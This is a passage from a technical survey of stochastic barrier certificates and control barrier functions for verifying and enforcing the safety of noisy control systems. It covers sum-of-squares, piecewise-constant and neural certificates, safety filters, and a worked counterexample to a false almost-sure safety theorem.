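- From any safe state, the next state always lies in one fixed closed and bounded set.
- Sets of very small volume have a very small probability of containing the next state, uniformly over all safe states outside the target.
- The true success probability is strictly above the required threshold at every initial state.

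The proof starts from a possibly discontinuous L that satisfies the discounted condition, and approximates it from below by a continuous function that is accurate everywhere except on a set of tiny volume. By the fourth assumption, the system rarely lands in that set, so the error in E[L(next) | x] is small enough to fit within the strict margin. The proof then replaces the continuous function with a polynomial, which is also smooth. This uses only a little more of the margin, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired.

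The assumptions exclude some common models. The random walk fails the third assumption because Gaussian noise can carry the system any distance. The drone model in which wind disturbs only the velocity fails the fourth because its possible next states form a set of zero volume. The convergence theorem for grids doesn't cover this drone model either.

Xue states the theorem for a condition with an extra constant β:

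L + β ≤ γE[L(next)],

with L at most −β/(1 − γ) on the unsafe set. This constant adds no strength. The function ((1 − γ)L + β)/(1 − γ + β) satisfies the discounted condition without β and proves the same probability. The existence result therefore applies to the simpler condition too.

### Why existence does not make the search easy

The theorem gives no upper limit on the polynomial's degree. A smaller margin between the threshold and the true value requires a more accurate approximation, which is likely to need a higher degree. Xue tested this on two systems with two state variables each, using simulation to estimate the success probability from the worst starting state.

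| System | Simulated success probability | Highest threshold proved | Degree needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift towards a small target | 0.8445 | 0.80 | 10 |
| | | 0.83 | 16 |
| Faster system with a larger disturbance | 0.5815 | 0.40 | 8 |
| | | 0.50 | 16 |
| | | 0.55 | 18 |

These results use γ = 0.9999. With γ = 0.9, the search on the slow system failed at every degree up to 20, even for the lowest threshold tested, 0.70. The target is at least eight steps from every starting state, so the discounted success probability is at most 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, and no degree could have reached the threshold.

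A polynomial of degree 18 in two variables has 190 coefficients. In six variables it has 134,596.

The bounds for the multiplicative-noise system also approach the true value slowly as the degree rises. Chen and colleagues take the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 as the target and prove lower bounds on the probability of reaching it safely within 50 steps. The true probability is 0.7708, and their bound is 0.2027 with degree 2, 0.4953 with degree 10 and 0.6080 with degree 14. They use a related finite-horizon condition and fix α at 1.06, which may explain part of the gap.

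A failed search is also ambiguous because the claim may be false or the degree may be too low. To find out which, an analyst can also search for a lower bound on the failure probability. The discounted condition gives such a bound if the unsafe set replaces the target and there is nothing to avoid. If L ≤ γE[L(next)] on the safe set, L ≤ 1 on the unsafe set, and L is bounded on the safe set, then the system eventually fails with probability at least L(x_0). If this lower bound exceeds the upper bound that the analyst hoped to prove, the search for a safety certificate can stop.

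### Stochastic invariants for wider specifications

Some requirements involve more than avoiding one set or reaching another. For example, a delivery drone may have to keep returning to its charging station forever. Stochastic invariants reduce the quantitative part of such a problem to safety. A set of states I is a stochastic invariant if the probability that the system ever leaves I from a given start is at most p. A barrier certificate that treats the states outside I as unsafe can prove this bound. If a second argument shows that all runs that stay in I, except a set with probability zero, meet the requirement, then the requirement holds with probability at least 1 − p.

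*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) proves that this method can come as close to the true probability as desired for every requirement that doesn't depend on a finite initial part of the run. To see why, let s(x) be the probability of meeting the requirement from x under a fixed stationary policy. Then s(x[k]) is the probability of success given the run up to step k. With probability one, it tends to 1 if the run succeeds and to 0 if it fails. Let I be the set of states where s is at least some small δ > 0. While a run stays in I, s cannot tend to 0, so with probability one, a run that stays in I forever succeeds.

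The quantity 1 − s(x[k]) is a nonnegative martingale, and it rises above 1 − δ when the system leaves I. By Ville's inequality, the system therefore leaves I with probability at most (1 − s(x_0))/(1 − δ). If the true success probability is 0.9 and δ is 0.01, this bound is about 0.101, so the method can prove a success probability of at least about 0.899. Constructing this particular I requires knowing s, so in practice the analyst has to search for a simpler set that works nearly as well.

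## Finding a certificate by polynomial optimisation, piecewise functions and neural networks

The conditions on B have to hold at infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one state at a time. Practical methods restrict the search to a family of functions for which a computer can find a candidate and prove that it meets the conditions everywhere. The usual families are polynomials, functions that are constant on each cell of a grid, and neural networks. For polynomials, one convex optimisation does both the search and the proof. Training a neural network produces a candidate but does not prove that it meets the conditions, so a separate program has to check it.

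### Sum-of-squares programming

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. For example, 2x² + 2x + 1 equals x² + (x + 1)². Sum-of-squares programming requires a polynomial to be a sum of squares rather than just nonnegative, which is a stronger condition but much easier to test. The software puts the monomials up to half the polynomial's degree in a vector z and writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalue. In the example, z is (1, x) and the rows of Q are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Matching coefficients gives linear equations in the entries of Q, so the search for Q is a semidefinite program.

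Most barrier conditions need to hold only on a particular set. Suppose this set consists of the states where a polynomial s is nonnegative, and we want to show that another polynomial r is nonnegative there. It is enough to find a sum-of-squares polynomial m, called a multiplier, for which r − ms is also a sum of squares. Then r ≥ ms ≥ 0 wherever s ≥ 0, though r may be negative elsewhere.

The inputs are polynomial dynamics with a fixed policy, the moments of the noise, the horizon H, a degree for B, and polynomials s_0, s_s and s_u that describe X_0, X_s and X_u. The method has four steps:

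1. Write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients.
2. Substitute the dynamics into B, expand, and replace each power of the noise with its expected value. For Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, odd powers average to zero, v² to σ² and v⁴ to 3σ⁴. The result, E[B(next) | x], is a polynomial in x whose coefficients are linear in those of B.
3. Require B and the following three polynomials to be sums of squares, where the multipliers m_u, m_0 and m_s are unknown sums of squares too:
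   - B − 1 − m_u s_u
   - γ − B − m_0 s_0
   - B + β − E[B(next) | x] − m_s s_s
4. Minimise γ + βH.

The output is a polynomial B and the failure bound γ + βH, which covers every start in X_0.

Santoyo and colleagues use the more general condition with B/α in place of B. Since α and B are both unknown, their product makes the problem non-convex, so they solve it separately for each α on a list and keep the best result. For each α they minimise γ + β, whatever the horizon, and call this a heuristic. The sum gives too little weight to growth over long horizons. When αβ − α + 1 ≥ 0, the actual bound is linear in γ and β for a fixed α, so the solver could minimise it directly.

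### Two certificates with all their multipliers

For the random walk, s_u is x² − 1, s_0 is 0.0625 − x² and s_s is 1 − x². The table gives a complete certificate for x² and another for x⁴.

| | B = x² | B = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| E[B(next) given x] | x² + 0.01 | x⁴ + 0.06x² + 0.0003 |
| γ | 0.0625 | 0.00390625 |
| β | 0.01 | 0.0603 |
| m_u | 1 | x² + 1 |
| m_0 | 1 | x² + 0.0625 |
| m_s | 0 | 0.06 |

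In both columns, the three polynomials with multipliers in step 3 are identically zero, which counts as a sum of squares. For x⁴, the last of them is

x⁴ + 0.0603 − (x⁴ + 0.06x² + 0.0003) − 0.06(1 − x²) = 0.

The function x² grows by 0.01 at every state, safe or not, so its growth condition needs no multiplier. The growth of x⁴ increases with distance from the centre and exceeds 0.0603 outside the walls, so its condition needs a multiplier, here 0.06, to restrict it to the safe set.

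Over ten steps, x² gives a failure bound of 0.1625 and x⁴ gives 0.607. Over a single step, x⁴ is slightly better, with 0.064 against 0.0725, because it is flatter near the start and its faster growth adds to the bound only once.

### A case study, and a reason to check the output

Santoyo and colleagues tested the method on a population model with two variables. The next value of x₁ is 0.5x₂, and the next value of x₂ is 0.5x₁ + 0.95x₂ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The system fails if x₁² + x₂² reaches 2 within two steps. With B of degree 8, they obtained these results:

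| σ | Upper bound on failure probability | Simulated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.051 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.118 |

The bounds are roughly five to twelve times the simulated values. They appear to apply to a single starting state, because the first bound is below 0.075, the value of γ reported for the whole initial set.

A guarantee of this size cannot hold for the published initial set, the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.5. The state (0.48, 1.12) lies in this disc, but even without noise it moves in one step to (0.56, 1.304), which is unsafe. Either the set is a misprint or the polynomial does not meet its conditions. The published growth constraint also subtracts a multiple of s_u, which should be s_s. Taken literally, this allows B to grow too fast inside the safe set. A certificate is useful partly because others can check it without repeating the search,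 but they need the coefficients and multipliers.

Rounding is another reason to check, because solvers work with finite precision and a matrix that should have no negative eigenvalues may have a slightly negative one. The analyst can recompute γ and β from the returned polynomial with interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding errors.

A search may also fail because being a sum of squares is a stronger requirement than being nonnegative. The two are equivalent for polynomials in one variable, but some nonnegative polynomials in two variables, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, are not sums of squares. Dynamics with sines or neural networks are not polynomial, so the analyst first has to enclose them between polynomials, which loosens the bound.

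### Piecewise-constant certificates

Small obstacles are particularly hard for polynomials. B has to rise to 1 on the obstacle and fall again on the other side, and a polynomial of moderate degree can't do this without staying high over much of the safe set. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by giving B a constant value b_i on each cell C_i and the value 1 on the unsafe set. Any value above 1 there would only increase the expected growth of B from neighbouring safe cells.

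The inputs are the cells, the horizon and the intervals for the transition probabilities that the finite abstraction also uses. The unknowns are the values b_i and the numbers η and β. The program minimises η + βH subject to:

- 0 ≤ b_i ≤ 1 for every cell.
- b_i ≤ η for every cell that meets X_0.
- The largest value of t_u plus the sum of t_j b_j, over all permitted transition probabilities t, is at most b_i + β for every cell.

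The last condition multiplies the unknown b_j by the unknown t_j, so the program is not linear as it stands. Linear programming duality removes the product. For any number μ, the largest expected value is at most

μ + the sum over j of the larger of h_j(b_j − μ) and l_j(b_j − μ),

where l_j and h_j are the lowest and highest probabilities of moving to cell j, and the sum includes the unsafe set with b = 1. The best choice of μ makes this an equality. The program can therefore treat μ as another unknown for each cell and drop t altogether. Mazouz and colleagues use an equivalent form with about 2K² unknowns for K cells, which soon becomes too large.

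They also give two faster algorithms. One keeps a short list of transition distributions for each cell and finds the best b against the listed distributions. It then finds each cell's worst distribution by sorting, adds it to the list if it makes b grow by more than the current β, and repeats. It reaches the optimum after finitely many rounds. The other adjusts b by gradient descent on η + βH. It can be stopped early and still give a valid, though looser, bound, because any b between 0 and 1 is a valid certificate when β is set to its largest growth over all cells.

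The table shows some of their lower bounds on the probability of staying safe for ten steps. The times for the piecewise method include calculating the intervals.

| System | Polynomial | Piecewise constant |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no obstacles | 0.992 (degree 36, 458 s) | 0.992 (64 cells, under 0.1 s) |
| Two dimensions, two small obstacles | 0.075 (degree 30, 197 s) | 0.927 (2,926 cells, 69 s) |
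| Four-dimensional wheeled robot | 0 | 0.998 (2,400 cells, 2,057 s) |
| Six-dimensional quadrotor, two obstacles | 0 | 0.900 (46,656 cells, 2.9 hours) |
| Eight-dimensional quadrotor | 0 | 0.560 (128,000 cells, 11.6 hours) |

For the two-dimensional system with obstacles, a neural certificate also reached 0.93 but took about an hour. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor, simulation suggests a true safety probability of about 0.95, so the bound is still loose. The number of cells needed grows steeply with dimension. The robot and the six-dimensional quadrotor use time steps of 0.01 seconds, so ten steps cover only 0.1 seconds of motion.

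These comparisons omit the backward recursion on the grid. With the same cells and intervals, it always gives a bound at least as good as a piecewise-constant certificate does, because the recursion's values never exceed b_i + βH. The recursion needs only H rounds of sorting, and on the random walk its bound with 100 cells is better than any additive certificate can achieve. However, the piecewise certificate is a single function that does not depend on time, and it bounds the failure probability for every horizon at once.

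### Training a network does not prove anything

A neural network can represent an irregular B without a grid of stored values, and it can handle dynamics that are not polynomial. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, train one by sampling states and gusts and minimising

(1 − κ) × violation + κ × (γ + βH).

The violation term is positive where B is negative or where it is below 1 on the unsafe set. The second term is the failure bound, with β estimated from sampled gusts. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls by 3 per cent after each of 150 rounds of training, to about 0.01. The main aim of training therefore shifts from tight bounds to valid ones. Mathiesen and colleagues evaluate the terms over a small box around each sampled state, which makes gaps between samples less likely.

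Even a loss of zero on the samples would not prove a bound. Suppose a machine breaks with probability 0.001 per step, and the program estimates the expected growth of B from 16 simulated steps. With probability 0.984, none of those steps contains a breakdown, so the estimate leaves out the risk of one. The conditions could also fail at states between the samples, and a controller might steer the system towards those states. The network is only a guess until a verifier has checked the conditions everywhere, and the guess can come from any source, including a value function learned in reinforcement learning.

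### Checking a network cell by cell

The verifier divides the state space into cells and bounds the network's output over each. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron from the bounds on the previous layer. For example, a network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because at least one term is always zero.

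Linear bounds preserve this connection. On the same interval, max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1. Splitting the cell at zero also works, even with plain intervals, because only one term is active in each half. Mathiesen and colleagues combine the two techniques in a verifier that computes linear bounds, discards cells that cannot affect the result, and splits the rest.

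There is no general formula for the average output of a network, so the verifier bounds the expected value of B at the next state. It divides the range of the noise into cells too, bounds B(next) on each, and adds these bounds, weighted by the probability of each cell, to calculate a sound β. A candidate that grows faster than intended still gives a valid guarantee, though a weaker one.

With three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, Mathiesen and colleagues report these lower bounds on the safety probability:

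| System | Best polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear | 0.999761 | 0.999969 |
| Two-dimensional polynomial | 0.681 | 0.992 |
| Three-dimensional car | None found | 0.870 |

The polynomial search took minutes on the linear system, while training and checking a network took a few hours on each.

Mathiesen and colleagues set B to zero outside a bounded domain that contains the safe and unsafe sets. With unbounded noise, the system can jump past the whole domain in one step, and such a jump adds nothing to the failure bound. If the domain for the random walk were [−1.1, 1.1], a walk at the wall would leave the domain in one step with probability 0.16, and the certificate would treat those runs as safe. Setting B to 1 outside the domain would fix this. The correction is probably small if the domain extends many standard deviations beyond the safe set.

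### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues use a reach-avoid supermartingale in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* to guarantee that a system reaches a target G. This is a nonnegative function Q that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Q's expected value must also fall by at least ε per step from every state outside G where Q is at most 1/(1 − p).

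We can prove that the system reaches G safely with probability at least p by stopping each run when it reaches G or when Q reaches 1/(1 − p), whichever comes first. Until then, the expected value of Q falls by at least ε per step. It starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, so the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε, and each run stops with probability one. By Ville's inequality, Q reaches 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p. All other runs reach G without entering X_u, because Q is at least 1/(1 − p) there.

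The required decrease applies on a region that depends on Q itself, which makes a direct search by convex optimisation difficult. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang et al., 2025) discusses an alternative with two functions and convex conditions. One function is an ordinary infinite-horizon barrier certificate, and the other falls by a fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. But together they require the system to stay safe forever, even after reaching the target. For a bounded safe set and Gaussian noise, the only lower bound they can prove on the probability of success is therefore zero, even if the system usually reaches the target before leaving the safe set.

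### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues train the controller and Q together. The inputs are the dynamics, the noise distribution, the sets, the probability p and a limit L_f on how fast the next state can change with the present state and action. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train an initial controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set.
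2. Place a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point.
3. Train both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at selected grid points, with a penalty on steep networks.
4. Check the conditions over the whole state space.
5. If the check succeeds, return the controller, Q and the guarantee p. Otherwise, add the states where it failed to the training set, refine the grid, and go back to training.

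The loop may also run out of time, in which case the answer is "unknown".

For the starting and unsafe sets, the verifier uses interval arithmetic on cells. For the expected decrease, it checks a stricter condition at each grid point z:

E[Q(next) | z] < Q(z) − τK, where K = L_Q(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_Q and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of Q and the controller, which limit how steeply each can change. Moving from z to a state x at most τ away changes the action by at most L_π τ and the next state by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The expected next value of Q therefore changes by at most L_Q L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and Q itself by at most L_Q τ. These bounds add up to τK, so an expected decrease of more than τK at z guarantees an expected decrease at x. Steeper networks need a finer grid, so training penalises large Lipschitz constants.

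The first two columns of the table compare joint training with a method that learns a function for reachability alone and computes the safety probability afterwards. In the last column, joint training starts from a poor controller, trained with 20 rounds of initial reinforcement learning instead of 100.

| Task | Reachability first | Joint training | Joint training from a poor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
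| Two-dimensional linear system with limited control | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum (angle and angular velocity) | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed |
| Collision avoidance with two obstacles | Failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

When Žikelić and colleagues kept the poor controllers fixed and trained only Q, they could not certify any of them. Changing the controller to suit the certificate was therefore necessary for two of the tasks. On the linear system, the poor initial controller led to a higher certified probability than the good one. The certified probabilities depend on how well each search went, so they can't be used to rank the controllers by their true success probabilities.

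### Why a logarithm allows a coarser grid

Q must be steep when p is close to 1. For p = 0.999999, Q has to rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least a million on the unsafe set. If the sets are one unit apart, L_Q is at least 999,999. The verifier applies this constant everywhere, including near the initial set, where Q is small and may be almost flat. At an initial state, the expected decrease can't exceed 1, because Q is at most 1 there and never negative. The check can therefore succeed only if τ is below about one millionth.

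Badings and colleagues proposed logarithmic certificates to deal with this problem. The network represents W = ln Q, which has to rise only from 0 to 13.8. The expected decrease becomes

ln E[exp(W(next)) | x] ≤ W(x) − ε.

This requires Q to fall by a fixed percentage per step. Cao and colleagues describe a closely related multiplicative condition that gives the same kind of guarantee, provided Q stays above some positive number outside the target.

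The verifier can use the same argument with the Lipschitz constant of W in place of that of Q. If W(next) changes by at most c for every gust, exp(W(next)) changes by a factor of at most exp(c), and taking the logarithm gives a change of at most c.

Suppose Q falls by 10 per cent per step and L_f(L_π + 1) is 3. In the original check, at a state where Q = 1, the decrease is 0.1 and K is at least 4 million, so τ must be below 0.000000025. In the logarithmic check, the decrease is 0.105 and K can be as low as about 55, so τ can be nearly 0.002. In two dimensions, the larger τ reduces the number of grid points by a factor of several billion.

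### Neural certificates in continuous time

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) covers what happens between time steps by replacing the expected change in one step with the infinitesimal generator. The verifier then needs bounds on the network's first and second derivatives but doesn't have to average over gusts. The network must be twice differentiable in the state, so it can't use the ordinary max(0, x) neuron.

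Their certificate covers systems that should reach a target, avoid an unsafe set on the way, and then remain in the target. It uses a function Q and four levels, a < b < c < d. Q is at most c at the start and at least d on the unsafe set, and the region where Q ≤ b lies inside the target. Wherever Q is between a and d, its expected rate of change must be negative. By the same argument as in discrete time, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − c/d. With c = 1 and d = 10, this bound is 0.9.

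Neustroev and colleagues give 1 − a/b as the probability of remaining in the target. By Ville's inequality, the probability that Q rises from a to b before falling back below a is at most a/b. But their conditions don't limit the growth of Q where it is below a. A system that drifts outwards from the middle of this region keeps returning to its edge, and each return is a new chance to leave the target. If the noise can carry the system from this edge out of the target, it will eventually leave with probability one. Also requiring that Q not grow on average where it is below a would fix this, because Q would then be a supermartingale for as long as it stayed below b.

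## Barrier conditions that choose the control action

The expected value of B at the next state depends on the action taken now, so a barrier condition can be used to choose actions as well as to check a fixed policy. Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, call a nonnegative function B a control barrier certificate if every state has at least one action a for which

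E[B(next) | x, a] ≤ B(x) + β.

If B is also at least 1 on the unsafe set, a policy that always picks such an action satisfies the earlier bound of γ + βH, where γ is the highest value of B on the initial set.

### Searching for B and the policy together

When the policy is fixed, the unknown coefficients of B enter the barrier condition linearly, and the search is convex. Both properties are lost when the policy is also unknown. Suppose we can steer the random walk, so that x[k+1] = x[k] + u[k] + v[k], and we look for a policy u = −gx and a certificate B = bx². The expected next value of B is b(1 − g)²x² + 0.01b, which is not linear in the unknowns b and g because it multiplies b by (1 − g)².

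No change of variables that preserves averages can make the problem of finding a policy and a certificate together convex. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions is also a solution. But a drone facing a building can pass it on the left or on the right, and each route has a policy and a certificate that prove it safe, while the average of the two policies flies the drone into the building.

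A common remedy is to alternate. The analyst fixes a policy and finds the best B, then fixes B and improves the policy, and repeats. The bound never gets worse, because the previous pair remains available at each step. For the steered walk, let the control be at most 0.05 per step in either direction:

1. With no steering, B = x² gives a failure bound of 0.1625 over ten steps from the usual initial set.
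2. With this B fixed, the best action at every state is to steer towards the centre as far as the limit allows. The bound stays at 0.1625, because B still rises by 0.01 at the centre.
3. With this policy fixed, cosh(10x)/cosh(10) becomes a good certificate. Its expected value rises by at most 0.00006 per step, and the failure bound falls to 0.0011.

Without steering, the certificate in step 3 would be useless because its expected value rises by 0.65 in one step at the wall. Step 2 also shows that the policy update should reduce the expected value of B at as many states as possible, even if the bound does not change.

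Alternation can stop at a solution that is only locally best. If the first policy passes the building on the left, small improvements will not find a better route on the right. The policy update can also be hard, especially in discrete time. In continuous time, the update is convex for a fixed B if the action enters the drift linearly, because the generator is then linear in the action. In discrete time, B(next) is usually a polynomial in the action of the same degree as B. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, criticise an earlier sum-of-squares method because it can produce discrete-time controllers only for affine B (a linear function plus a constant).

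Jagtap and colleagues use sum-of-squares optimisation for polynomial systems with continuous actions and counterexample-guided synthesis for systems with a finite list of actions. In the finite case, at least one action must satisfy the inequality at each state, which again makes the problem non-convex. The synthesis works like the learner-verifier loop, except that a state counts as a failure only if every action violates the inequality there. The final B determines the regions where each action is allowed. They tested the two approaches on room heating and on a four-dimensional model of a car keeping its lane. They warn that a certificate may not exist and that no algorithm is guaranteed to find one when it does.

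Control barrier certificates can also handle rules about the order of events. Suppose a drone may visit area P or area Q, but not both, so it breaks the rule by visiting them in either order. One certificate bounds the probability of reaching either area from the start, and two more bound the probability of going on to the other area. If the first bound is 0.1 and the other two are 0.2, each order has a probability of at most 0.02. Jagtap and colleagues add these to get 0.04, although 0.02 also bounds the total here because the 0.1 already covers both possible first visits. The controller switches policy when the drone reaches its first area.

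### The safety filter

A safety filter changes another controller's action only when that action would violate the barrier condition. Work on filters usually describes safety by a function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative on the unsafe set, such as the distance to the nearest wall. Higher values of h mean greater safety, the opposite of B. If h never exceeds a number M, the two are related by B = 1 − h/M.

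At each moment, the filter receives a proposed action and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_proposed|² over the actions u that satisfy the barrier condition.

If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter returns it unchanged.

For continuous time, Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, considers systems of the form

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + s(x) dW

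and requires

∂h/∂x (f + gu) + ½ tr(sᵀ (∂²h/∂x²) s) ≥ −h.

The second term comes from the noise, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The whole left-hand side is the generator applied to h, which is the expected rate of change of h. The condition therefore allows h to fall on average, but more and more slowly as the system approaches the boundary. Because the condition is linear in u, the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, which a small onboard computer can do many times a second.

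For dx = u dt + 0.1 dW with walls at −1 and 1 and h = 1 − x², the condition is −2xu − 0.01 ≥ −(1 − x²). At x = 0.9 it allows any u up to 0.1, so the filter reduces a proposed action of 0.5 to 0.1. At the wall x = 1, it requires u ≤ −0.005. Without the noise term, the filter would allow u = 0 there.

When h is linear, its second derivative is zero, so the noise term disappears from the condition. The filter then allows the same actions whether the noise is weak or strong.

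### The false guarantee of safety with probability one

A function h that satisfies this condition is called a zeroing control barrier function, because h falls to zero at the boundary of the safe set. If a system without noise starts in the safe set and the action satisfies the condition at all times, the system stays there forever, because h can fall no faster than an exponential decay and so never becomes negative. The condition does not guarantee this for a system with noise, so Clark's theorem that such a system also stays in the safe set forever with probability one is false.

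A one-dimensional example shows this. Let h = x, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0, and let

dx = −x dt + dW.

The drift of h is −x, which equals −h, and the second derivative of h is zero, so the condition holds everywhere as an equality. But the drift only pulls x towards zero, and the noise then carries x across zero. In the long run, x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½, so it is negative half the time.

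The crossing probability can be computed exactly because, once the process has reached zero, it is equally likely to be on either side at any later time. The probability that it has crossed by time t is twice the probability that it is negative at time t. Starting from x = 1, the crossing probability is 0.58 by time 1, 0.94 by time 3 and 0.99 by time 5, and it tends to one as t grows.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that Clark's theorem conflicted with an earlier result on exit times, and they gave an example of a system that meets the theorem's condition but can leave the safe set. Clark, writing with Fan (2023), then showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* that both the theorem and its proof were wrong. Their even simpler counterexample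 is Brownian motion with no drift, again with h = x.

The original proof chose a small level θ and divided time into successive periods when h was above or below it. It proved an inequality on each period by induction and assumed that the periods together covered all of time. This assumption fails because Brownian motion, once it reaches a level, crosses it infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. So and colleagues show that all the crossing times in the proof then coincide, which means the induction proves the inequality only up to the first crossing.

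They list five later papers that had relied on the false guarantee. The condition still gives a bound over a finite time. If the expected rate of change of h is at least −kh, and h never exceeds M, then

probability of staying safe until time T ≥ (h(x_0)/M) e^(−kT).

This is the earlier continuous-time bound with B = 1 − h/M. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) states it with M in place of k in the exponent, but the paper's inequalities give k.

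The guaranteed safety probability depends strongly on k. In the example with h = 1 − x², starting from x = 0.25 and running for ten units of time, Clark's condition has k = 1 and guarantees a safety probability of only 0.00004. With k = 0.01, the guarantee rises to 0.848, but the filter has to intervene more often. No smaller k is possible here because at x = 0, where h reaches its maximum of 1, the noise lowers h at a rate of 0.01 whatever the action.

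Wang and colleagues propose a condition with k = 0, which would guarantee a safety probability of h(x_0)/M for all time. But in this example, no action can satisfy the condition at the centre. With limited control, no valid condition could give this guarantee, because persistent noise eventually drives the system out of a bounded safe set.

### Why reciprocal functions keep the guarantee

Clark's paper also contained a theorem about reciprocal control barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. The simplest is B = 1/h. The theorem requires the expected rate of change of B to be at most α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Clark's proof used the same induction, but So and colleagues found a different proof. The guarantee therefore still holds for any start inside the boundary.

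If h is bounded, the finite-horizon barrier bound gives a short proof. The expected rate of change of B is then at most some constant β, so the probability that B reaches a level K by time T is at most (B(x_0) + βT)/K. B must pass every level K before the system can leave the safe set, and this bound tends to zero as K grows, so the probability of leaving by time T is zero. The argument fails for a zeroing function because h only has to decrease by a finite amount to reach zero.

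The price is the control effort. Let m be the drift of h and r the strength of the noise in h. Applying the condition to B = 1/h gives

m ≥ r²/h − h²α(h).

As h approaches zero, the controller has to push the system away from the boundary at a speed that grows like 1/h. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW and a boundary at x = 1, so h = 1 − x. Without noise, u = −1 is enough at the boundary because it cancels the drift. Noise tightens the reciprocal condition to u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h. (The paper has 2σ²/h, which is twice the correct noise term.) For σ = 0.1, u must be below about −2 at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary, and below about −11 at a distance of 0.001.

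Even with unlimited control, the push must grow fast enough as h approaches zero to keep h from reaching it. In the case m/r² = c/h^p, studied by So and colleagues, h can reach zero with positive probability if p is below 1 and the noise does not vanish, even though the push is unbounded. If p = 1 and c is at least ½, or if p is above 1 and c is positive, h never reaches zero. The condition for B = 1/h corresponds to p = 1 and c = 1, twice the minimum of ½, while the condition for B = 1/√h corresponds to p = 1 and c = ¾.

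Real motors have a maximum thrust, and a digital controller cannot react between updates. Either limit breaks the guarantee if the noise remains active at the boundary. A filter based on a reciprocal function may still work well on a real drone, but it then needs a finite-horizon bound on its failure probability.

### Discrete-time filters and their bounds

In discrete time, the filter requires

E[h(next) | x, u] ≥ ρh(x),

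where ρ is between 0 and 1. A lower ρ allows the system to approach the boundary faster. If h is at most M everywhere, Cosner and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that

failure probability over H steps ≤ 1 − ρ^H h(x_0)/M.

The theorem also allows a constant on the right-hand side of the condition. Substituting B = 1 − h/M turns both versions into the bounds already derived for B.

A filter can overestimate safety if it evaluates h at the expected next state instead of averaging h over the possible next states. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most its value at the average point. For h = 1 − x² and noise with variance 0.01, the difference is exactly 0.01, which the filter has to subtract. The second-derivative term plays the same role in continuous time.

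The optimisation can also be non-convex, because h(next) need not be a concave function of the action. For instance, the region outside a round obstacle isn't convex. In a simulation of a two-legged robot, *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) replaces the obstacle with a straight line that touches it on the robot's side, and requires the robot to stay on that side of the line. The distance to the line is never greater than the distance to the obstacle, and the condition becomes linear in the next position.

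The natural h for this robot, its distance from the obstacle, has no upper limit M, so the bound above does not apply. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames therefore use Freedman's inequality, which needs two other limits. In a single step, h must never fall more than δ below its expected value, and its conditional variance must be at most σ². Then

failure probability ≤ (q/(a + q))^(a + q) e^a, where a = ρ^H h(x_0)/δ and q = σ²H/δ².

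Here a is the remaining margin, measured in units of the largest possible step, and q is the total variance in the same units. The proof applies the supermartingale argument to an exponential of the process, similarly to how the random walk example used the hyperbolic cosine.

We can compare the bounds on a version of the random walk in which each step is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The standard deviation is still 0.1, but now the steps are bounded. From 0.25, the walk cannot reach the left wall in ten steps, so h = 1 − x, the distance to the right wall, is a valid choice. The expected value of h doesn't change, which means ρ = 1, and h cannot exceed 1.75 within ten steps.

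| Safety function | Inequality | Failure bound over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | Ville (M = 1.75) | 0.571 |
| 1 − x² | Ville (M = 1) | 0.1625 |
| 1 − x² | Freedman | 0.461 |
| 1 − x | Freedman | 0.101 |
| Exact probability | | 0.0117 |

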